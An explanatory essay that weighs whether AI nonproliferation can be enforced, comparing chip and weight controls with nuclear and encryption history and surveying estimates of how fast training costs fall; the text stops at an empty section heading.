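# Can AI nonproliferation be enforced as capabilities become cheaper and spread?

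## What is AI nonproliferation, and why is its enforceability disputed?

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Critics say that no government can enforce it for long because training gets cheaper, a finished model is a file that is easy to copy, and rival states publish their own models. Defenders answer that the most capable models still depend on advanced chips, large data centres and skilled people, which remain scarce enough to control.

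The term "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, oppose nonproliferation for AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) gives three examples of it: export controls on hardware or software, licences for building or distributing powerful AI, and bans on models that anyone can download. They also use the term more loosely, for a "mindset" that includes making a model forget dangerous knowledge before its release. The dispute over enforcement is mostly about the narrower sense, rules that restrict access to the technology.

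### Basic terms

Current AI models consist largely of weights, which are numbers learned in training. Using the weights to produce answers is called inference. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the weights private by selling access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights.

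An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. People who download a model therefore cannot always use it.

Compute is computing power. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. They usually measure a data centre's compute by counting its chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so today's frontier model will be an ordinary one in a few years.

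### Four routes to a new actor

If one developer's model has a capability that a government wants to keep from others, that capability can reach a new actor in four ways.

The new actor can train a model with its own data, chips and engineers. This takes the most money and hardware, but the original developer has no control over it.

Distillation is a cheaper method, in which the newcomer collects a stronger model's outputs, often by paying for API access like any other customer, and trains its own model to reproduce them. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. They are also asking Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can work together to prevent it.

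Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone with enough hardware to run it. This is permanent, because a company can switch off an API but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this "irreversible proliferation" in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

Others can obtain a model's weights through a leak or theft even if its developer meant to keep them private. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names hacking and insider espionage as the means, and criminal enterprises and hostile states as possible thieves. A thief who keeps the weights secret adds only one actor to those who have the model, but posting them online makes them available to anyone, just as if the developer had published them.

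Publication and theft both let people obtain a model without training it. Restricting who may buy chips for a large training run therefore does not directly prevent either, and much of the disagreement below arises because people are thinking of different ways to obtain a model.

### The argument that enforcement is futile

Narayanan and Kapoor put their case in a few paragraphs, under a heading which calls nonproliferation infeasible to enforce. Laid out as premises, it goes like this:

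1. The technical knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods.
2. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the barrier to entry.
3. Well-funded organisations and states can already pay. Even the cost of a state-of-the-art model is insignificant to them, so keeping them out would take international coordination on an unprecedented scale.
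4. Malicious actors can simply ignore licensing requirements.

The conclusion is that enforcement has to become harsher as capabilities become cheaper. Inspectors can watch the data centres while only a few sites are able to train a powerful model, and they lose that option as the number of such sites grows. (The essay also objects that nonproliferation would concentrate the market and create single points of failure, which bears more on whether the policy is wise than on whether anyone could carry it out.)

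In 2026 the same two writers restated the argument in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They added that open-weight models and widespread API access leave a gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities of "at most a few months, not years". They regard chip export controls as a modest and defensible way to keep a national lead, but a far less effective way to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation. Their claim about the gap is roughly in line with a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported by Hedlin, that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. However, seven months is long for "a few", and the estimate covers only that field. API access also differs from open weights because a developer can withdraw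 it.

The premises apply to different actors. The claim that the rich can pay is about states and large companies, while the claim that malicious actors ignore licences is about criminals and terrorists, most of whom cannot pay for a frontier training run. Even a state that could easily afford the run needs chips, and export controls exist to stop it from buying them.

The point about licences is also weaker than it sounds, since a licence can bind the supplier instead of the malicious user. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it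 disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. This did not depend on any user's willingness to obey the law. But the directive was blunt, cutting off Americans along with everyone else, and it had this effect only because Anthropic still held the weights and had not published them.

### The argument that scarce hardware makes enforcement possible

Supporters of nonproliferation usually begin with the damage that a single misuse of AI could do. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* sets out their argument before rejecting its last step. They argue that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and that these skills could at some point make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Enough groups want to do such things that some will try, existing defences will not reliably stop them, and one success could kill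 thousands or millions of people. Supporters conclude that the only remedy is to keep the models out of these groups' hands.

For the clearest statement of that view Toner points to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their programme has three parts:

- compute security, which means tracking where advanced chips are so as to restrict their spread;
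- information security, which means locking down the weights of models that people could misuse;
- AI safeguards, the technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

Of the four routes, compute security addresses independent training, information security addresses theft and publication, and safeguards address what customers can do through an API. The programme is deliberately limited. Its purpose, Toner stresses, is to stop malicious actors such as terrorist groups, and it leaves rivalry between great powers to deterrence. So the best-known defence of nonproliferation does not promise to keep powerful AI from a state like China.

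Writers on compute governance, the use of computing power as a lever for regulating AI, supply the reasons for thinking that hardware is controllable in the first place. Sastry and colleagues compare it with the other ingredients. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, and once someone has published them the cost of another copy is close to nothing. Compute differs in four respects:

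- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. One estimate that the paper cites put the number of data centres in the class used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at only about 140 in 2023.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can refuse others the use of it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment.
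- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed, which is more than anyone can do with talent.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared in 2024, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing processors of this kind for data centres.

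These are the properties of a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot quickly replace. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay says that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, but the two positions are closer than they seem. Sastry and colleagues claim that hardware is a bottleneck for making a frontier model, while Kapoor and Narayanan are worried about who can use one a few months later. Sastry and colleagues concede that individual copies of a finished model run on relatively little compute and are easy to distribute, and that the computers running them are extremely difficult to find. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing out of any controls on compute. Among the things that could defeat such controls, they list algorithmic progress and specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute.

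### Why both sides can be right about cost

A simple model by Pilz and colleagues shows how falling costs can undermine control over a capability while leaving the leaders in front. Let *i* be the money that an actor spends on training compute and *p* the performance of the resulting model. Then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and depends on the price of hardware, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both functions improve over time. Hold *p* fixed, and the investment needed to reach it falls, so that more and more actors can afford it; the paper calls this the access effect. Hold *i* fixed, and the performance it buys rises, which is the performance effect.

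In a hypothetical case where the two improvements together double what a dollar buys every year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million three years later. A developer still spending $1 billion could by then train a model that would originally have cost $8 billion. The old capability would have spread to anyone with $125 million, but the leading developer would still be ahead.

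The model assumes that everyone has equal access to the improvements. In practice, according to the paper, leaders widen their advantage by raising their budgets faster than others and keeping some of their methods secret. However, smaller actors catch up once a task reaches a ceiling on useful performance.

Toner distinguishes between limiting who can build the best models at any given time and preventing novices from reaching a fixed capability, such as engineering smallpox. The first goal stays feasible for as long as the best models need enormous clusters of chips. The second is different because the cost of reaching a fixed capability drops every year, regardless of what happens at the frontier. In her example, export controls are useless against someone stacking eight AI chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of players who can assemble hundreds of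 thousands.

### Enforceable against whom, for what, and for how long

A definition of nonproliferation also needs to specify whether the aim is to deny an actor a capability indefinitely or only to delay when the actor gets it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) says that export controls may slow competitors but cannot keep up with a technology that is cheap to copy. These claims can both be true because the first concerns delay and the second concerns denial.

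Toner rejects indefinite denial of dangerous capabilities as ineffective and invasive, but she favours limited efforts to delay their spread. She calls the time gained an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon have and can prepare for it. She also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something like a delay of a year or two. Much of the public argument is therefore between people who would accept similar measures.

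The author lists also overlap. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers on compute discussed above. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which he also co-wrote, warns that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and urges governments to prepare society for the spread.

Enforceability also depends on who is being denied the technology. A rival state can fund its own training runs and spies, and foreign licensing law does not bind it. A company mostly complies because it has offices, bank accounts and cloud contracts. A criminal group will not comply, but it cannot build a large data centre, so it depends on what others publish or fail to guard. An individual has a home computer and an internet connection. States that cannot deny each other much may still agree about criminal groups and individuals.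 According to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), US media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was one of three AI topics scheduled for the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, though neither government had confirmed it.

Each combination of actor, capability and aim turns on a different fact:

| Who is to be denied | Capability | Likeliest routes | What a government must control | Fact that decides between denial, delay and neither |
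|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Training frontier models | Independent training, distillation, theft | Advanced chips, API access, security of weights | How much time chip controls add, and whether copying cancels it |
| Company under a cooperating government | Training frontier models | Independent training, distillation | Licences, chip sales, cloud services | Whether a run of that size stays visible as costs fall |
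| Criminal or terrorist group | A fixed capability, such as attacking a power grid | Published or stolen weights | Publication by every developer able to reach that level | How soon an open-weight model reaches it |
| Individual | The same fixed capability, on hardware at home | Published weights | Publication, and perhaps rented computing power | How soon a model small enough for that hardware reaches it |

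The rows are linked, because if a rival state's companies reach a capability and publish the weights, the criminal group gets it too, however well other governments police their own developers. On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had displaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, the writing of the parts of websites that users see. A ranking in one kind of programming is weak evidence of ability in hacking or biology. The model is also far too large to run on a home computer, so the individual in the bottom row would have to rent the hardware.

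## What do nuclear and encryption controls show?

Supporters of AI nonproliferation point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have, eighty years after the first was built. Critics point to encryption software, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s before it relaxed the rules. AI is like encryption software in that a model's weights are a file, and like nuclear weapons in that making it requires scarce industrial goods, in this case the chips used for training.

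### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that bombs use, and the rest is chemically identical to it, so separating the two takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the spent fuel. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, argued in Asterisk in 2023 that these materials are the limiting factor in building a bomb. The knowledge of how to build one did not stay secret for long, but a government can still watch the plants that produce the material.

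Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share weapons technology, and the other members promised not to acquire it. In return, the others got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks, with no deadline. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the materials and sites that each country declares.

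Those inspections can miss whatever a country leaves off its list. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. It responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more data and quicker access, but the protocol binds only the states that accept it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote. The treaty also lets members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a country can obey every rule and still be, as he puts it, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon".

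### Far fewer states armed than experts expected

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) compares six decades of forecasts with what happened. In February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons within ten years. He expected others to follow because production costs might fall by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy spoke publicly of 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995.

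Only two of the eight countries on McNamara's list, China and Israel, had a bomb by the date he gave, though India and South Africa built theirs later. The CIA did no better in 1975. It named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, later did.

McNamara's reasoning about cost resembles today's argument that cheaper training will spread AI. Yusuf finds that early forecasters put too much weight on technology and too little on whether a country wanted the bomb. But they did not always overestimate the danger. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

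### How much was due to the chokepoint?

Enriching uranium for weapons became much easier, but the number of nuclear states barely changed. Enrichment at first consumed nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s engineers had gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. A plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, according to a passage from Kemp's article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

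Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

The spread slowed down at that point, when it should have sped up if scarce material had been the main thing holding states back. Seven states acquired the bomb by 1974, in about thirty years, and only three have done so in the half-century since: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. (South Africa later dismantled its six weapons, which leaves nine nuclear states.) Many others could have followed. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges but never built a weapon, and Kemp thinks most such states valued their economic and security ties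 more than a bomb.

Governments worked hard to bring about that choice. The United States used sanctions, leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes and cooperation with the Soviet Union, among other methods (Bell et al., 2023). It also protected its allies on condition that they did not acquire nuclear weapons. Protection alone may not have been enough to restrain West Germany, which pursued the bomb from 1954 to 1969. Gerzhoy studies that case in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* and concludes that a patron may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. Israel used force, bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

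Nobody can say exactly how much each measure limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nicholas Miller stresses the effect of American sanctions since the 1970s. A critic in a roundtable on his work for ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, replies that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, began restricting nuclear trade in the same years. Still, the timing suggests that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material did most to keep states from the bomb in the early decades. Later, it mainly slowed them down and gave inspectors somewhere to look, while alliances and threats discouraged countries that could have gone further toward a bomb.

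### Where nuclear controls failed

A. Q. Khan, the engineer who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed proliferation, even though the theft and sales look like a failure of control. The plans were incomplete, described a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and came without the designers' unwritten knowledge of why they had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one and needed six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed basic machines themselves.

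The customers also became easier to catch because they all bought the same parts. British and American intelligence had infiltrated the network by 2000. In 2003 they intercepted a ship bound for Libya with parts they had tracked from the factory.

Montgomery's conclusion is too generous to the controls, because Pakistan still got the bomb. His comparison also assumes that Khan's customers would have chosen a simpler design and made it work without help. That is doubtful for Libya, whose programme lacked trained people and infrastructure, according to Khan. The six-year figure also comes from Kemp, who uses this history to argue that export controls cannot stop a competent state.

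Nonproliferation succeeded only temporarily in North Korea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) credits the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States, with freezing the country's plutonium programme for eight years. During that time North Korea began a secret enrichment programme, and the United States, which had repeatedly failed to meet its own commitments, abandoned the deal. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was of a plutonium bomb, so Khan's centrifuges did little to hasten it, although Montgomery accepts that they have since added to the stockpile.

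### How control of encryption failed

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US State Department classed it as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Officials feared that its spread would make it harder to intercept the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug traffickers. The government criminally investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email-encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), for publishing encryption software on the internet. It dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

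Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written as a doctoral student. The department said he did, and at first it said the same about the academic paper explaining his method. He sued. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. President Clinton then moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules, and Bernstein challenged those too. In May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld his victory two to one.

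That decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), was narrow. The judges objected to a licensing scheme with no clear criteria, no firm time limit and no court review. They declined to say that all software is expressive, and they left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version a computer runs. The dissenting judge considered even source code mainly a tool, and quoted an Ohio court that had taken the same view in 1998.

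According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision and agreed to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules for open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but the executive branch relaxed the controls itself.

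By then the government had little left to control. The source code for Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program, took up fewer than four printed pages. The Commerce Department's rules covered code on a floppy disk but exempted the same code in print, so a foreigner could buy a book and type in the code. The government also restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, a common mathematical tool that Bernstein could use to build an encryption program. He had designed Snuffle partly to expose this gap, and the program would run on an ordinary computer. Online shops and banks also came to depend on encryption, which made the restrictions costly to lawful businesses.

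### Weights and chips compared with both

| | Encryption software | Model weights | Enrichment plant | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Almost free | Almost free | A new plant | Another manufactured chip |
| How a newcomer makes it | Programming from published mathematics | A training run, or distillation from another model | An engineering programme | Chip factories that very few firms can run |
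| What using it requires | An ordinary computer | Anything from a personal device to a server cluster | Uranium and trained staff | Electricity, and a data centre for large jobs |
| Lawful demand | Commerce and private messages | Most kinds of office and research work | Reactor fuel | Computing of nearly every kind |

The most important similarity between model weights and encryption software is that one published copy is enough to supply everyone. But weights are harder to produce, and the largest models need hardware that few people own. Weights are easier to use than stolen nuclear plans, because Khan's buyers had to rediscover what the designers knew, while anyone with suitable hardware can run a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it.

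In Bernstein, the Ninth Circuit protected encryption source code because programmers write it for other people to read. Nobody reads model weights that way, so they are closer to object code, on which the court gave no opinion. An American ban on publishing weights might therefore survive a similar challenge, especially if it had clear criteria and prompt review by a judge.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan treat both histories as warnings. Nuclear control, they write, required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was "at least somewhat enforceable" only because a bomb is hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck in AI. They add that the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years, while new digital technologies would keep prompting new controls. They cite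 encryption as a technology that the government restricted for fear that criminals would use it, and that became the foundation of digital security after the restrictions ended.

Their account of encryption is sound, but the nuclear history fits their argument less well. Kemp's evidence suggests that the need for enriched uranium stopped being a strong barrier to proliferation decades ago, yet the nonproliferation regime held. Governments also had to strengthen the regime several times. They tightened export rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, and export rules again after A.Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed.

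Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, gives the opposite answer about AI. Like Sastry and colleagues, he thinks that computing power is the most likely bottleneck and that outsiders can find the clusters used for training. Advanced computing resembles uranium enrichment in the 1940s, because both involve few producers and large sites that use a lot of power. Advanced chips may be a tighter bottleneck than enrichment is now, since no country can make them with a few dozen technicians and $20 million. But the centrifuge removed a physical barrier to enrichment, and algorithmic progress could undermine chip controls in the same way.

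Chips also enter the process at a different point than fissile material does. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, so a state that steals a design still has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. But someone who obtains published or stolen weights can skip the training run that chip controls are meant to prevent.

Civilian use makes chips harder to police than fissile material. Power stations mostly run on uranium far below weapons grade, and an inspector can measure how enriched a sample is. The same chips that train a dangerous model also run chatbots and scientific simulations for millions of lawful customers, and Robichaud concedes that it is hard to tell whether someone is using them for good or ill. But civilian demand gives suppliers some leverage. Miller finds that nuclear energy programmes make a state better able to build weapons, but also make a secret weapons programme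 easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A country whose industry depends on imported AI chips is exposed to similar pressure until it can make its own.

Persuading states to forgo AI is much harder than persuading them to forgo nuclear weapons. Most governments concluded that they could be safe and prosperous without nuclear weapons, but few would conclude the same about a technology they expect to use throughout their economies. They might still agree to renounce particular uses, such as designing pathogens. Criminal and terrorist groups have no alliances or trade agreements to lose, so keeping a capability from them depends almost entirely on controlling model weights and hardware.

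## How fast do training costs fall?

Training the best model in the world costs more each year, which limits how many developers can compete to be first. But training a model as good as last year's best costs less. How fast that cost falls determines how long everyone else has to wait for the same capability, and so how long a nonproliferation policy can delay its spread.

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues collected. That is growth of about 2.8 times a year. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the growth in frontier costs at 2 to 3.5 times a year. Costs have risen even though each operation has been getting cheaper, because developers use far more operations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues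 (2025) cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. But the growth need not be steady. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI, notes a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

Falling training costs are easiest to see in image recognition. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of the original training cost.

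### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Part of the fall comes from hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI processors doubled their computing power per dollar about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Specialised features, such as calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, added up to another factor of ten.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a training run needs. The most important example is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory network) after it appeared in 2017 and now underlies almost all language models. Another improvement came in 2022, when a paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase model size and training data at the same rate. They had been increasing model size much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language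 models* (2024) that this correction alone cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four.

Better data may matter even more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a small-scale test comparing the effects of improvements in model design and training data since 2019. They replaced the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with that of the recent OLMo-2. They also replaced a dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted with UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset for which a trained classifier picks out the most useful text. The better data helped more than the better model design, although they describe crediting data engineering with most of the progress of those years as a naive reading.

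Epoch AI's essay similarly concludes that much of the efficiency gain must come from data, including synthetic text and the outputs of stronger models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different.

A company can keep its data private more easily than it can stop others from having the same idea. But the UltraFineWeb dataset is open source, so a newcomer gets at least some of this progress for free.

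### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers usually combine algorithms and data into one number, *g*, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks each year. If a capability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*ᵗ

The formula leaves out falling hardware prices, which also make each remaining operation cheaper. It also assumes that *g* is the same every year and for training runs of every size. The estimates of *g* that Epoch AI reviewed range from about 1.1 to 300, including margins of error.

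The most widely quoted value, about 3, comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, where a model scores well if it predicts the next word accurately. They started from a known scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and found the rates of improvement that best fitted the results. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so *g* is 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

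That estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that teaches current models to reason step by step. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's essay, a researcher who worked on the 2024 paper concedes that this assumption is false. He also reports an objection by Parker Whitfill, another researcher, that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

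Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a value of about 6 by a different method. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then had to work out how far extra compute alone moves a model up the scale. For this they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the members of a generation share the same data and algorithms. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Better methods added 0.297 points a year at the frontier, so

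*g* = *e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The answer is very sensitive to the figure of 0.168, which varies across the three generations of Llama. The first generation implies a *g* of 5, Llama 2 implies 4, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1, which would mean no progress, and 50.

The highest prominent estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly developers can match a capability level that someone else has already reached. For each of several capability levels, the author picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line gives a *g* of 16. An average that weights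 the levels by the author's judgement gives about 60. The author forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

These numbers are higher partly because they include gains from later stages of training. But trend lines fitted to only a handful of models are unreliable, and Epoch AI mentions cases where the method has produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000 a year. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the result an overestimate because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data, and added that later models do more reasoning. The author accepted the first two points as important limitations but regarded reasoning as real progress. That is correct, though a model that reasons at length may be expensive to use even if it is cheap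 to train.

Other estimates fall in between. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge, which Epoch AI translates into a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the figure was about 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against being reassured by the agreement between such numbers, because they measure different things. One estimate of 3 comes from price trends among open models and has little to do with training. Epoch AI's essay gives an estimate of about 10 times a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, but a government can't tell from it whether a barrier will last for months or for years.

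### Whether small developers benefit as much

All of these estimates treat *g* as the same for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions saved the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they cut compute by less than a factor of ten. But the switch from the LSTM to the transformer saved a larger proportion in larger runs. It cut compute by a factor of 7.9 at one level of prediction error and by a factor of 29 at a lower level, which takes a larger run to reach.

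Extrapolating that pattern to the scale of 2023 training runs (about 10²² operations), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or about 2.1 a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total factor could be as low as 20. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large computing budgets.

This offers only limited reassurance for nonproliferation, because it hinders a hobbyist much more than a second-tier company. A modern AI chip performs 10¹⁶ operations in about half a minute. A company or state that hopes to copy a frontier model has vastly more compute than that and can already exploit the transformer's advantage at large scale.

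The experiments also leave a lot of room for doubt. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or later stages of training.

Their paper also implies that past values of *g* may overstate future gains. If developers keep training larger and larger "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only part of the model works on each word, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with size. But it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model needs half as much compute at every size. Anyone who wants to match today's best model with less compute has to improve on today's methods. If the historical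 gains came mostly from using one old invention at ever larger scale, the barrier will fall more slowly than the historical *g* suggests.

MIRI's data are evidence against that hopeful reading. They show that the compute needed to catch up fell steeply from 2023 to 2025, even though the transformer was already standard.

### How long a compute barrier lasts

Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until it takes only *C*₁ is

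*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln *g*

The table applies this to an actor limited to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the original amount, and to one limited to 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of it.

| Yearly gain *g* | Where the value comes from | Months until 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Months until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 26 | 74 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 18 | 50 |
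| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 8 | 24 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 7 | 20 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 5 | 13 |

According to Toner, many advocates of nonproliferation would be content with a delay of a year or two. Limiting a rival to a fifth of the leader's compute delays it by at least a year only if *g* is about 5 or less. Limiting the rival to a hundredth gives a delay of more than a year under every estimate in the table, and about four years if *g* is 3.

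The dollar cost of training falls faster than the amount of computing power it requires, because chips also improve. If computing power per dollar continues to double every two years, each operation will cost about a quarter as much after 50 months. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that bans training runs above a certain size would also have to keep lowering the limit.

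### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million paid for

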